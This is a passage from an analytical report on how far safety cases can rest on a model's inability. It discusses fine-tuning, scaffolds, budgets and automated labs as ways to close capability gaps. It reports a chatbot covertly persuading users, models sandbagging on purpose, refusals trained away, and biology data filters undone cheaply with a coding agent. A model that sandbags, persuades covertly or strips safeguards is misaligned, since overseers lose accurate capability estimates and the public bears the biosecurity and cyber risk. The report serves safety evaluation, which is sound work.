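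One group used a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against each user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them ended with a single openly persuasive conversation. The open conversation moved support for a hypothetical $1,500 monthly payment by 21 percentage points in the intended direction. Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved it by 1 point (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7). On a more sensitive three-question scale, the hidden effect was statistically significant but about a tenth as large as the open one.

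The chatbot's main difficulty was finding opportunities to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the users it was supposed to persuade never saw the topic mentioned. This happened even though the topic was chosen for its links with money and work, and changes to the service partway through encouraged people to discuss the economy.

Even among users who received a persuasive message because of the hidden instructions, the estimated effect was only about a fifth of the open conversation's, so the rarity of these messages doesn't fully explain the weaker effect. A passing mention is much less persuasive than a sustained argument. In a typical conversation where the hidden persuasion appeared, the chatbot wrote 54 words about basic income, compared with the 212 words it wrote in the open conversation.

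Timing may also exaggerate the gap between open and hidden persuasion. Velez and colleagues measured the open conversation's effect immediately, but many of the hidden messages were days or weeks old when their effect was measured. Among users who had an opening for the topic in the last 24 hours, the hidden effect was about three times as large as it was overall. Those users were not a random group, but the pattern fits the fading that Hackenburg and colleagues found. After a few months, the gap might be much smaller than 20 points.

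Even though the instructions were restrained, users rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company could make its chatbot argue harder or raise politics more often, but that would be easier to catch. It could also train a model for persuasion instead of just changing its instructions, but this experiment didn't test that.

These limits concern opportunity rather than ability. In a separate test, both models behind the chatbot strongly changed people's views on basic income when the conversation was about that topic. A developer could cite the chatbot experiment as evidence that hidden persuasion through an everyday assistant has small effects in that setting, but not as evidence that the models can't persuade. Someone using the same models to text voters or run a scam would choose the subject and start the conversation, and would mainly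 need to get people to reply.

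## What fine-tuning does to a gap

An attacker who can download a model can also train it further. Premise 3, that a failure at execution survives the strongest realistic elicitation, must therefore also hold after fine-tuning. A gap between recognition and execution is a reason to doubt that it will, because a common way to improve a model is to train it on its own attempts, with the model or its testers judging which ones are good.

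### How training turns recognition into execution

This kind of training repeats three steps:

1. The model makes many attempts at each task.
2. A verifier scores them. It can be the model itself, another model or an automatic test.
3. Training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

Suppose a model succeeds in 10% of its attempts, and the verifier approves 90% of the successes and 10% of the failures. Out of 100 attempts, the verifier keeps nine successes and nine failures. If the model learns to imitate these, its success rate rises to 50%. If the verifier's errors are random, a second round raises the rate to 90%. If it approves the same failures every time, the model now produces only attempts that the verifier approves, so a second round filters out nothing and the rate stays at 50%.

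Song and colleagues list three conditions for a model to improve this way. Its attempts must vary in quality, the verdicts must be informative, and the updated model must match the quality of the attempts that passed the filter. One round then improves the model by at least the generation-verification gap, their measure of how much filtering raises quality, minus anything lost in the update. When they ran the process on school mathematics with four models of 7 to 72 billion parameters, the gap fell nearly to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for small and large models.

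In the same study, a 7-billion-parameter model was more likely after training to give a correct answer within a few attempts, but less likely to give one within a large number. It may have stopped producing rare correct answers that it couldn't recognize as correct. This training could therefore make the model somewhat less useful to an attacker who can make many attempts and check them reliably. Some of the improvement in the two smaller models came only from learning to put their answers where the marking program looked for them.

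A model can improve by training on its own verdicts, even though it receives no new information. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) explains this as "sharpening". A model can easily calculate the probability it assigns to a given answer, but finding its most probable answer can require an enormous search. Training on the answers it rates highly does some of that search in advance. In their analysis, training the model to imitate its best attempts works if the original model already gives good answers enough probability. Reinforcement learning that explores unusual answers can sometimes work without this condition.

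Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, compare the gap to potential energy in physics:

d*U*<sub>s</sub>/d*t* = −α*E*  and  d*U*<sub>v</sub>/d*t* = −β*E*

Here *U*<sub>s</sub> is the model's uncertainty about its ordinary answers, *U*<sub>v</sub> is its uncertainty about the answers it selects after checking, and *E* grows with the difference between them. Production improves faster than checking (α is larger than β), so the difference shrinks and progress slows. Both uncertainties approach a limit exponentially.

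Suppose α is three times β and training closes an initial gap of 10 units. *U*<sub>s</sub> then falls by 15 units and *U*<sub>v</sub> by 5, so the model ends up producing better answers than it could select at the start. If this is right, training can raise a model's execution above its initial recognition score. But the equations describe the shape of the curves without deriving it from how models work, and their measure of quality is mostly the model's own certainty, which can rise when the model is wrong. Sun and colleagues also found that a better outside verifier improves the result, so an attacker can use one to make up for a model's poor judgment.

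### When training stalls

Training of this kind has nothing to reward if the model never succeeds. A model that succeeds once in 20 attempts supplies about 50 successes in 1,000, while one that succeeds once in a million will almost certainly supply none. A short test can't reliably distinguish the two, because the first model would still fail 50 attempts in a row about 8% of the time. A developer who reports no successes in 50 attempts therefore has not shown that training would stall.

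Partial credit makes training less likely to stall. If a task has ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it completes about one attempt in a thousand. A verifier that can score each step separately can reward at least one success in nearly every attempt. Exploit benchmarks that score partial progress were built for testing, but they could supply training rewards equally well.

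Training can also stall when right answers are so rare that even a fairly good verifier approves mostly wrong ones. In the basketball test by Davidson and colleagues, GPT 5.4 wrongly accepted 12% of altered scores. If it listed 1,000 plausible scores for a game it couldn't recall, including the right one, its own check would pass about 120 wrong scores and at most one right one. Training on the approved answers would then teach it mostly errors.

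### Hidden ability or new ability?

If a model's score jumps after fine-tuning, the training may have taught it something new or only brought out an ability it already had. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, studied the second possibility by deliberately hiding abilities. They trained models to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. They used the password to measure each model's full ability, then tried to recover that ability without it.

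On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries so little information. Demonstrations from a weaker model recovered less, however many the researchers used. They point out that this weakens Anthropic's tests of Claude 3 for dangerous abilities, which relied on demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

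Greenblatt and colleagues also tried training without good demonstrations, using only feedback on whether each answer was right or wrong. In one version, the model made 640 attempts in each of 50 rounds and learned from the best 64. This recovered most of the hidden ability in coding. It worked less well in competition mathematics, where the locked model imitated a very weak model and so rarely reached a right answer. A model locked into producing random text did not improve, as the theory would predict.

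More recent tests use models whose abilities are better hidden. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute and its partners split into two teams. One built five models, some of which underperformed on purpose, and the other had to identify which ones did. Training on one correct demonstration of the test task restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. Training on a different task did not do this for a model that underperformed only on a set of hacking challenges. A developer who trains only on harmless tasks, to avoid training on dangerous ones, could therefore miss this kind of sandbagging.

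Even with training, the second team classified only two of the five models correctly, because honest models sometimes improved too. These misclassifications matter less for an inability argument, which depends on the model's best score rather than on why its earlier score was low. Taylor and colleagues caution that a model with its own reasons to underperform might be harder to unlock than one trained to underperform.

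Testers can sometimes recover hidden performance by altering a model's internal activity instead of fine-tuning it. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) recovered 94% to 101% of the hidden performance in eleven password-locked models, about as much as fine-tuning did. An alteration developed on grade-school science questions also recovered hazardous knowledge that a model had withheld. But they needed a different alteration for each way of inducing sandbagging (prompts, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning), so testers may have to know or guess how the sandbagging arose.

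In all these experiments, the researchers knew the model already had the ability, so the results don't show how much fine-tuning can add to a model that lacks it. They do suggest a rough way to tell whether fine-tuning has exposed an existing ability or taught a new one. One demonstration can hardly teach a model to program, so if performance jumps sharply after one, the model almost certainly had the ability already. Slow improvement over thousands of examples is more consistent with learning.

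### Which gaps should close first

If the training depends on verdicts, gaps should close fastest where verdicts are quick, cheap and accurate. The password experiment used 32,000 attempts, a convenient number for comparing the three fields.

One of the exploit benchmarks in cybersecurity limits each attempt to two hours. If each attempt took that long, a thousand copies of a model could make 32,000 attempts in under three days, and a program could check every one. The checks would be good but not perfect, since a model can sometimes pass them without a real exploit, as in the Firefox work.

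In the Active Site biology trial, 153 people each made one eight-week attempt at the whole process. At that rate, 32,000 attempts would take more than 30 years. It is also hard to tell from a failed experiment which step went wrong. Robots could speed up the lab work, but cells would still need time to grow. But a computer can mark answers to written biology questions as quickly as it can check an exploit.

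Persuasion falls between the two. Experimenters have already recruited more than 70,000 people to talk to models, so a large company could afford 32,000 conversations. But each verdict is noisy because it depends on the listener as well as the argument. A model can replace the listener to save money, but the forum test suggests that it would often reward the wrong arguments.

If this is right, gaps in exploitation should close first and gaps in hands-on laboratory work last, with written biology closer to exploitation than to laboratory work. The evidence so far mostly fits. Success on Anthropic's Firefox test went from rare to routine within months, while nobody yet knows whether the better advice from 2026 models helps more novices complete laboratory work. The Firefox comparison doesn't isolate the effect of feedback, though, because newer models differ from older ones in many other ways.

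Persuasion fits the prediction less well, because models already outdo expert persuaders. They may have learned much of this skill from the many human arguments in their training text, before anyone rewarded them for changing minds. The prediction is about how quickly training closes a gap, not which ability starts out ahead. Rewarding persuasion directly has had mixed results. Fine-tuning open models on successful conversations added almost nothing, while a scoring model trained on people's reactions helped more.

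### OpenAI's worst-case test

In August 2025, OpenAI tested premise 3 on gpt-oss-120b before releasing it for anyone to download. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make the model as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity. They used OpenAI's best reinforcement-learning methods and assumed an attacker who had machine-learning expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing but could not build such a model from scratch.

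Researchers first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusals fell to nearly zero, and its general abilities did not suffer. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser and gave it questions from several expert datasets. They also had another model plant errors in existing laboratory protocols for gpt-oss to find, which provided quick feedback in a field that has little of it.

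On written questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version beat an approximate expert score of 20%. On finding faults in laboratory protocols, the fine-tuned version still scored below the experts. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to browser access and the end of refusals. Much of the released model's apparent gap was therefore due to unwillingness to answer.

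Fine-tuning changed the cyber results less. The researchers trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, and its score on harder, professional ones rose by less than the margin of error. In five simulated computer networks that required many steps in sequence, both the model and OpenAI's stronger o3 scored 0% unless they received hints. Three other approaches, including training the model to imitate another model's successful runs, added at most four percentage points. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them at least once.

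This result is compatible with the prediction that cyber gaps close first. All the biology tests were written questions, so feedback was quick in both fields, and the study did not measure hands-on work. The cyber model also had no refusals to remove. Most of its failures were general, such as giving up too soon or mismanaging its time. Because gpt-oss had already been trained extensively as an agent before its release, the easy gains had probably already been made, much as the mathematics experiments used up the gap after two or three rounds.

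OpenAI concluded that even the trained version did not reach its "High" danger level in either field. For a 2025 model and an attacker with this budget, that is fairly good evidence for premise 3, and much better than a test of the released version alone. The result is still a lower bound on what training could achieve. The researchers had no training examples of previously unknown flaws in real software, used simple scaffolds, and did not restore the hazardous documents that OpenAI had removed from the original training data.

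### Models that never learned the material

Removing such documents before training is the most promising way to make an inability last. *Deep Ignorance* tested this with models of 6.9 billion parameters, trained from scratch. The stricter of two filters used keywords related to biological threats and removed 8% to 9% of the documents. Models trained on the filtered data did no better than chance when the test scored each possible answer separately, so that they couldn't compare the options. Their other abilities showed no loss.

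The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on scientific papers about the missing subjects. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps and 305 million tokens, whereas defenses that developers add after the main training usually fail within a few hundred steps. Those defenses also wore off when someone fine-tuned the model on unrelated text, as an honest user might, but the effect of filtering did not.

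Sharpening theory predicts this result. A model can't draw on facts it never learned, so an attacker has to supply them, either through fine-tuning or in the prompt. For another test, the researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did well when the relevant abstract was in the prompt, so they lacked the facts but could still use them when given them. Circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material, stopped models from using the abstract. No combination of defenses withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

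*Deep Ignorance* is strong evidence against the view that a small amount of fine-tuning can restore any missing capability, but it doesn't help a developer who argues from a gap, because the filtered models failed the quiz. A model that passes the quiz but fails at execution already has the knowledge, so it lacks the protection that filtering gives. The experiment also used only multiple-choice tests and fairly weak models, so it doesn't show how filtering would affect a strong model's ability to help with laboratory work.

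Filtering has to be thorough. OpenAI had cut several biology datasets for gpt-oss by about half, but Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a comparable model trained without that cut.

More precise filters work better. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and word fragments from the training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a seven-thousandth of the computing power. The equivalent reduction from filtering whole documents was about thirtyfold, and both methods became more effective as models grew. The 7,000-fold figure measures how much the model failed to learn, not how hard the filter is to undo. Rathi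 and Radford also found their method about ten times as robust to fine-tuning as a leading technique for removing knowledge after training.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went further and trained a model to do worse on medical text while it learned everything else. At one billion parameters, an attacker needed over 20 times as much medical text to bring this model up to the level of an unfiltered one as they needed after filtering alone.

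These multiples start from a low base. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that someone with suitable data could reverse the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* for less than $100 of computing. The paper's own experiments used models trained on protein sequences instead of text. Removing viral proteins from the training data did more damage to larger models' predictions about viruses, and recovery cost more as the models grew. Even so, fine-tuning the largest model (3 billion parameters) on the removed data restored nearly all its performance for $47 to $79.

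An attacker may not need to retrain a biology model. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) examined Evo 2, a model of genetic sequences whose developers had left some viral data out of its training. A simple statistical readout of its internal activity predicted some properties of viruses about as well as a model trained on unfiltered data. Evo 2 had apparently learned enough from the remaining data to make up for what was missing.

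Computing is therefore a weak barrier, and the protection depends mainly on whether attackers can get the right data. *Deep Ignorance* notes that the biology papers used in its attack came from a project that cost over $200,000, and that truly dangerous material could be harder to collect. These obstacles would deter many people working alone. But once someone has assembled such a dataset and shared it, anyone who receives it can fine-tune a downloaded model for the price of the computing.

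## What scaffolding, tools and outside help do to a gap

Most people can't retrain a commercial model, but anyone with an account can build software around it, pay for longer runs, or get someone else to do the part the model can't do. Premise 3 therefore has to remain true when users have better software and bigger budgets, as well as when the model is fine-tuned. Premise 4, that nothing else supplies the missing ability, has to hold for every person and tool the user could bring in.

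### Try, check, retry

Many scaffolds run a loop in which the model makes an attempt, something checks whether it worked, and if it didn't, the model reads the result and tries again. Ben Asher and colleagues call the check a "task verifier", a trusted way to confirm that an agent has achieved its goal. Verifiers helped their model find the Firefox flaws. For repairs, they built two verifiers. One tried to trigger the original flaw after the fix, and the other ran the program's tests to see whether the fix had broken anything else. They report that reliable checks dramatically improve an agent's work, but they don't give success rates with and without them.

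Suppose a model succeeds in 1% of its attempts, each independent of the others. If the check never errs, the model has an even chance of succeeding within 69 attempts. The model itself hasn't improved, so the gain depends entirely on the check. The table shows how often the final result really works if the check always accepts a success, sometimes accepts a failure, and the model keeps trying until the check accepts something:

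| Chance that one attempt works | Check wrongly accepts 1% of failures | Check wrongly accepts 10% of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 9% |
| 20% | 96% | 71% |
| 50% | 99% | 91% |

Like fine-tuning, retrying should help most where checks are quick and reliable, as in cybersecurity. But unlike fine-tuning, retrying doesn't change the model, so an attacker has to work through the failures again with every new target.

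### The same model in different scaffolds

In ExploitBench, Lee and Brumley ran each model with and without extra help. Even without it, a model had a basic retry loop, since it could submit its work to the grader an unlimited number of times. The grader reported which capabilities the exploit had demonstrated, but not why it had fallen short. The comparison therefore measures what further scaffolding adds to that loop.

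In the coached condition, the software sent reminders. It told a model to submit something after fifty turns without a submission, to consolidate its progress when 75% of the turns had gone, and to carry on if it stopped early. GPT-5.5 also ran in Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool. The table shows the number of flaws, out of 41, on which three of the models reached each stage:

| Model and condition | Controlled access inside the sandbox | Access beyond the sandbox | Full takeover | Average cost per attempt |
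|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, bare | 13 | 2 | 0 | $51 |
| GPT-5.5, coached | 22 | 1 | 0 | $67 |
| GPT-5.5, in Codex | 20 | 1 | 1 | $10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, bare | 16 | 0 | 0 | $28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, coached | 8 | 0 | 0 | $20 |
| Mythos Preview, bare | 35 | 21 | 18 | $204 |
| Mythos Preview, coached | 37 | 27 | 16 | $299 |

Coaching helped GPT-5.5 a lot at the middle stage and not at all at the later ones. Gemini's score halved, but this may have little to do with the coaching. Connection failures that ended runs early became about three times as common, and Gemini reached the faulty code on 29 flaws instead of 40. Mythos Preview achieved two fewer takeovers, which could easily be chance with three attempts per flaw.

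Even a single takeover in Codex matters for a claim of inability, because a developer who had tested only the bare GPT-5.5 would have reported none. The bare model's partial scores were a warning, though, because on that same flaw it had already demonstrated every capability except the last. Codex also cost a fifth as much per attempt. Lee and Brumley ran only GPT-5.5 in its maker's tool, so their results don't show what the other companies' tools would add.

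Besides the pattern of failed attempts, the researchers give another reason to doubt that a larger budget would have helped the public models much. They say each new capability takes roughly ten times as many turns as the one before, but the turn counts they report don't grow that steeply. In its successful runs, Mythos Preview gained its first capabilities inside the browser engine within about 40 turns, controlled access by turn 60 and a full takeover between turns 110 and 200. A budget of several thousand turns might still have made little difference to the public models, but the experiment stopped at 300 turns and so didn't test this.

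In Zhang and colleagues' BountyBench, the choice of scaffold reversed the gap between attack and defense. Two models ran both in a commercial coding tool and in the researchers' custom agent, though the custom agent used a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning:

| Model | Scaffold | Exploit | Patch | Patch minus exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Codex | 47.5% | 90% | +42.5 points |
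| o3 | Custom agent | 37.5% | 35% | −2.5 points |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Code | 57.5% | 87.5% | +30 points |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Custom agent | 67.5% | 60% | −7.5 points |

These models were much better at repairing software than at attacking it when they used the coding tools, but not when they used the custom agent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that tools for reading and editing files help with repairs but not much with exploits. The custom agent could only issue terminal commands, but it was also limited to 50 calls to the model, and that limit may explain some of the difference.

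The scaffold also affected how often o3 refused. Its refusal rate was 14.1% in Codex but only 0.4% in the custom agent, whose instructions described the model as a cybersecurity expert working for a reward. But refusals can't explain why o3 repaired 22 more flaws in Codex.

The highest exploit score came from Codex for o3 and from the custom agent for Claude. Each of those 10-point differences is only four of the 40 flaws and could be chance. Even so, a developer who tests only one scaffold has little reason to assume an attacker would choose the same one.

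### What a larger budget adds

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how much more a model can do when testers let it run for longer. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes AISI's tests, which allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and similar tests by the security company Irregular, which allowed up to 1,000 turns. AISI also gave the models a tool that condensed their earlier work so they could keep track of a long run.

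Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. For about 8% of AISI's tasks, models succeeded only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones did. An attempt cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, so money would rarely stop an attacker from using the larger budget on a single task.

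To show why this matters for safety decisions, AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. An attacker with 50 million tokens could also make 25 attempts of 2 million each. If each attempt at any task has an independent 5% chance of success, there is a 72% chance that at least one of the 25 will succeed. But if the model always solves one task in twenty and never solves the others, repeating the attempts adds nothing. A tester can tell which case applies by recording which tasks each attempt solved.

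Raising the token budget eventually makes each success more expensive. Irregular proposes measuring this by dividing the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes. On difficult challenges, this figure first fell as the budget grew, because more attempts succeeded. It then rose, because the extra tokens mostly prolonged runs that had already gone wrong. The lowest point is a reasonable estimate of what a success would cost an attacker.

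A token limit alone can also make a model appear unable to do a task that it can do. To make comparisons over time, AISI caps attempts at 2.5 million tokens and uses a simple scaffold, and it acknowledges that this understates what models can do. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that under this cap, GPT-5.5 succeeded on every attempt at five of the six tasks that would take an expert more than eight hours, and that without the cap it also succeeded on every attempt at the sixth.

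The token budget also matters on AISI's cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks where an attack takes many steps. One range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt, finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16. Models completed more steps with larger budgets, and Mythos Preview was still improving at the 100 million token limit, so a larger budget could raise its success rate above 3 in 10.

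Mythos Preview failed to finish a second range, "Cooling Tower", which focuses on industrial equipment. The model got stuck in the range's ordinary computer systems before reaching the industrial part, so the failure didn't show that it lacked the skills for that part. By May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10 attempts and "The Last Ones" in 6. AISI points out that a developer can change its estimate of a model's abilities this much without releasing a new model.

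These results may not carry over to other fields. AISI cites work by METR suggesting that some software-engineering tasks don't benefit in the same way, and more tokens can't make a laboratory experiment run faster.

The ranges were also easier than many real networks. The model began with access to the network, nobody was defending it, and alarms had no consequences. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) tests AI agents as network defenders. Attacking agents succeeded 41% to 100% of the time against undefended ranges, but 0% to 55% of the time against defended ones. In one military scenario, Opus 4.6 as the defender kept the attacker out of all 15 computers. In a business scenario, it cut the number of compromised computers by 45% and tripled the time the attacker needed.

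This is good evidence that an attack that works against a passive target can fail against one with an active defender. The developer still can't claim that the model is unable to carry out such attacks, because it succeeded in some defended ranges and the developer can't assume that every target will have a defender.

### Other models and design software

An attacker can also switch models partway through an attack. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes a model that built on another model's progress in a target system, which saved time and money. Testing each model from a fresh start would miss this. Even if neither model could complete an attack alone, one might get far enough for the other to finish it.

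In biology, a language model can make up for skills it lacks by using specialized AI models. These models learn from biological data instead of ordinary text, and researchers use them to predict protein structures or design new proteins. They used to be hard to operate without computing skills. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black argue in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that coding agents can now operate these models and help remove their safeguards, and may increasingly help people build new models.

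The developers of Evo 2, a model of genetic sequences, left some viral data out of its training as a safeguard. Researchers later showed that fine-tuning could partly restore what this filtering removed. Lukosiute, an AI engineer with no background in biology, then repeated this with Claude Code over one weekend for about $760, and the agent never refused.

Evo 2 became clearly better at predicting the sequences it had just trained on, but its improvement on new sequences was smaller and not statistically significant (p = 0.10). Other public models already made better predictions. The expert who first did similar work took several weeks, but Lukosiute could use training code that other researchers had published since. When a restart wiped the agent's memory, the new copy failed to repeat a correction to the data, and Lukosiute didn't notice.

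The case study shows that an agent can replace much of the biological and programming knowledge involved, but not that someone without engineering experience could have supervised the work. The project also ended with a prediction program, and nobody had to make anything in a laboratory.

### Laboratories that carry out a model's plans

A model that cannot handle lab equipment can still contribute to laboratory work if skilled people follow its instructions. In OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025), GPT-5 proposed changes to a routine, harmless method of copying DNA in bacteria. Scientists at the startup Red Queen Bio carried out its proposals and uploaded the results, but offered no ideas of their own. The final method was 79 times as efficient as the original.

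Most of that gain came from a single batch of proposals rather than from retrying. GPT-5 proposed 13 versions of one part of the method in that batch, and the best of them improved efficiency 36-fold. For another part, it revised its proposals over five rounds, using the results of each, and achieved a 2.6-fold improvement. The laboratory therefore contributed mainly by finding out which of the model's ideas worked.

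That check was noisy because the scientists measured each proposal only once in the first screening. When they retested the eight most promising reactions, many of the gains shrank. The scientists also did the experiments competently, which most novices in the Active Site trial couldn't do. OpenAI's result is therefore strong evidence that a model can help people who already have laboratory skills, but weak evidence that it can replace those skills.

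A robot could replace people for some of the lab work. It took instructions in plain English and ran both the standard method and one of GPT-5's improved versions. The improved version was 2.13 times as efficient as the standard one when the robot did the work, and 2.39 times when people did. The robot was therefore nearly as good as a person for comparing the two methods, but it was much worse for making the product because it produced only about a tenth as many bacterial colonies.

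Automated laboratories can also speed up feedback. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to one to reduce the cost of making a protein without living cells, as they describe in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*. According to Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*, the system tested more than 36,000 mixtures in two months and cut the cost by about 40% from an earlier benchmark.

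This weakens the expectation that laboratory gaps will close last, which was based partly on how slowly people produce results by hand. Each test covered only one small reaction, not a whole process like the one in the Active Site trial. But if a task can be split into small, quick reactions, a model can get feedback on thousands of them.

AutoDNA, which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described in *Nature* in November 2026, automates more of the process. A user types a request, and AI agents plan the experiment, choose materials, write the code for the instruments, run them and analyze the results. Each instrument comes with a plain-language description of what it can do and how to use it (江, 2026, *人工智能原生科学实验室AutoDNA装置问世*). In the largest demonstration, AutoDNA took 11,382 hardware operations to store a message in DNA and read it back correctly.

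If a single uncorrected failure would have ruined that run, each operation would have needed a reliability of about 99.994% for even a 50% chance of success. AutoDNA must therefore have been extremely reliable, or something must have corrected its failures. People corrected some of them. Turner (2026) notes in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* that they stepped in after a few equipment failures. They also built and configured the laboratory, prepared and restocked its materials, and interpreted some of the results. According to InternetUA's *У Китаї створили лабораторію, якою керує штучний інтелект* (2026), they replaced used parts and serviced the machines as well.

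Much of this labor requires expertise, but the person who types the request doesn't have to provide it. That is a problem for a safety case that relies on the user's lack of tacit knowledge, since the user could rely on the skill of the people who built the laboratory. The demonstrations don't show how well this would work for dangerous tasks. They involved only DNA and RNA, with no living cells or animals, and Turner notes that they don't measure how much such a system helps a novice.

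### Materials, money and access

Automation can also make mistakes faster. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) lists contamination, mixed-up samples, unclear instructions, gradual drift and unnoticed failures. Unnoticed failures are especially bad for a retry loop because the model bases its next attempt on a false result.

At A-Lab, an automated materials laboratory, this kind of checking lagged behind production. The lab reported in a 2023 paper that it had made dozens of new materials within days. According to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*, the paper later needed a correction after outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new.

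For some biological design software, data costs much more than computing or programming. Righetti and colleagues estimate that training AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures, cost about $1 million in 2021 and might cost $50,000 now. The protein structures it learned from cost about $12 billion and took decades of laboratory work to collect. A coding agent can remove almost all of the programming work, but it doesn't produce that data. Righetti and colleagues think data may be a strong bottleneck, but they aren't sure, because some narrow and harmful uses might need much less of it.

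Physical materials are another barrier. Companies that make DNA to order can screen orders for dangerous sequences, and Righetti and colleagues expect such screening to be harder for an agent to get around than a filter on a model's training data. Laboratories that accept remote orders can also check them, and need to, because remote operation lets people run experiments without being there. *Automated Laboratory Security Tiers* includes remote operation in its definition of an automated biological laboratory. AutoDNA runs its code in a simulation first, which can catch errors such as taking a measurement before the sample is in the instrument. But Turner warns that the simulation doesn't detect a dangerous experiment that the agents have programmed correctly.

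These barriers may outlast a model's lack of know-how, because a better model doesn't give its user materials or a laboratory. But DNA suppliers, laboratory operators and dataset owners control these barriers, not the model's developer. A developer who relies on them for premise 4 needs evidence of how well those parties screen their customers, which tests of the model can't provide.

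## What a safety case may claim from a gap, and for how long

Premise 5 is that the model's inability lasts for as long as anyone relies on the safety case. A released model may later succeed at tasks it once failed because users keep finding better scaffolds and training methods, even though its weights, the numbers it learned in training, usually stay the same. Developers also keep building successors to which the old test results don't apply. A developer therefore needs to estimate when the argument will stop holding.

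### How long a margin lasts

Suppose ability doubles every *T* months, and the harm requires *m* times as much ability as the tested model has. After *t* months, ability has grown by a factor of 2^(*t*/*T*). It reaches the danger threshold when that factor equals *m*, which happens when

*t* = *T* × log₂(*m*)

METR measures a model's ability by its time horizon, the length of task it completes in half of attempts, where length is the time a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software tasks. At that rate, a fourfold margin would last two doublings, or about 7.2 months. The best public models have horizons of up to 27 hours, so for them a fourfold margin means a harm that would take a skilled person 108 hours, or nearly three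 working weeks.

| Margin | Months it lasts if ability doubles every 3.6 months | Months it lasts if ability doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3.6 | 7 |
| 4-fold | 7.2 | 14 |
| 10-fold | 12.0 | 23.3 |
| 100-fold | 23.9 | 46.5 |

The last column uses METR's estimate from 2025. Margins that sound large don't last long, because doubling the margin adds only one doubling time. A margin has to be tenfold to last a year at the current rate.

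METR's trend describes progress across successive models. A single released model should improve more slowly, since people can change only what they add to it. The 3.6-month figure is therefore cautious for that model but realistic for its successors.

The margin also depends on how often the model has to succeed. If the tasks a model completes 80% of the time are a fifth as long as those it completes half the time, in line with METR's earlier finding, a developer who required 80% reliability could describe the same fourfold margin as twentyfold and expect it to last 15.6 months. But an attacker who can try twice doesn't need 80% reliability, so the extra eight months offer no protection against that attacker.

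### Where the formula misleads

The margin is the less certain of the formula's two inputs. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data with different assumptions about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, and a 10% change would shift the 7.2 months that a fourfold margin lasts by about three weeks. But a systematic error in the task times as large as the variation between people would change models' horizons by a factor of 2.3. If that error affected the model's measured ability and not the danger threshold, a fourfold margin could last from 2.9 to 11.5 months.

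If elicitation was weak, the safe period can only be shorter than the developer estimated. For example, if a better scaffold would have doubled the model's horizon, the developer has overestimated the safe period by one doubling time.

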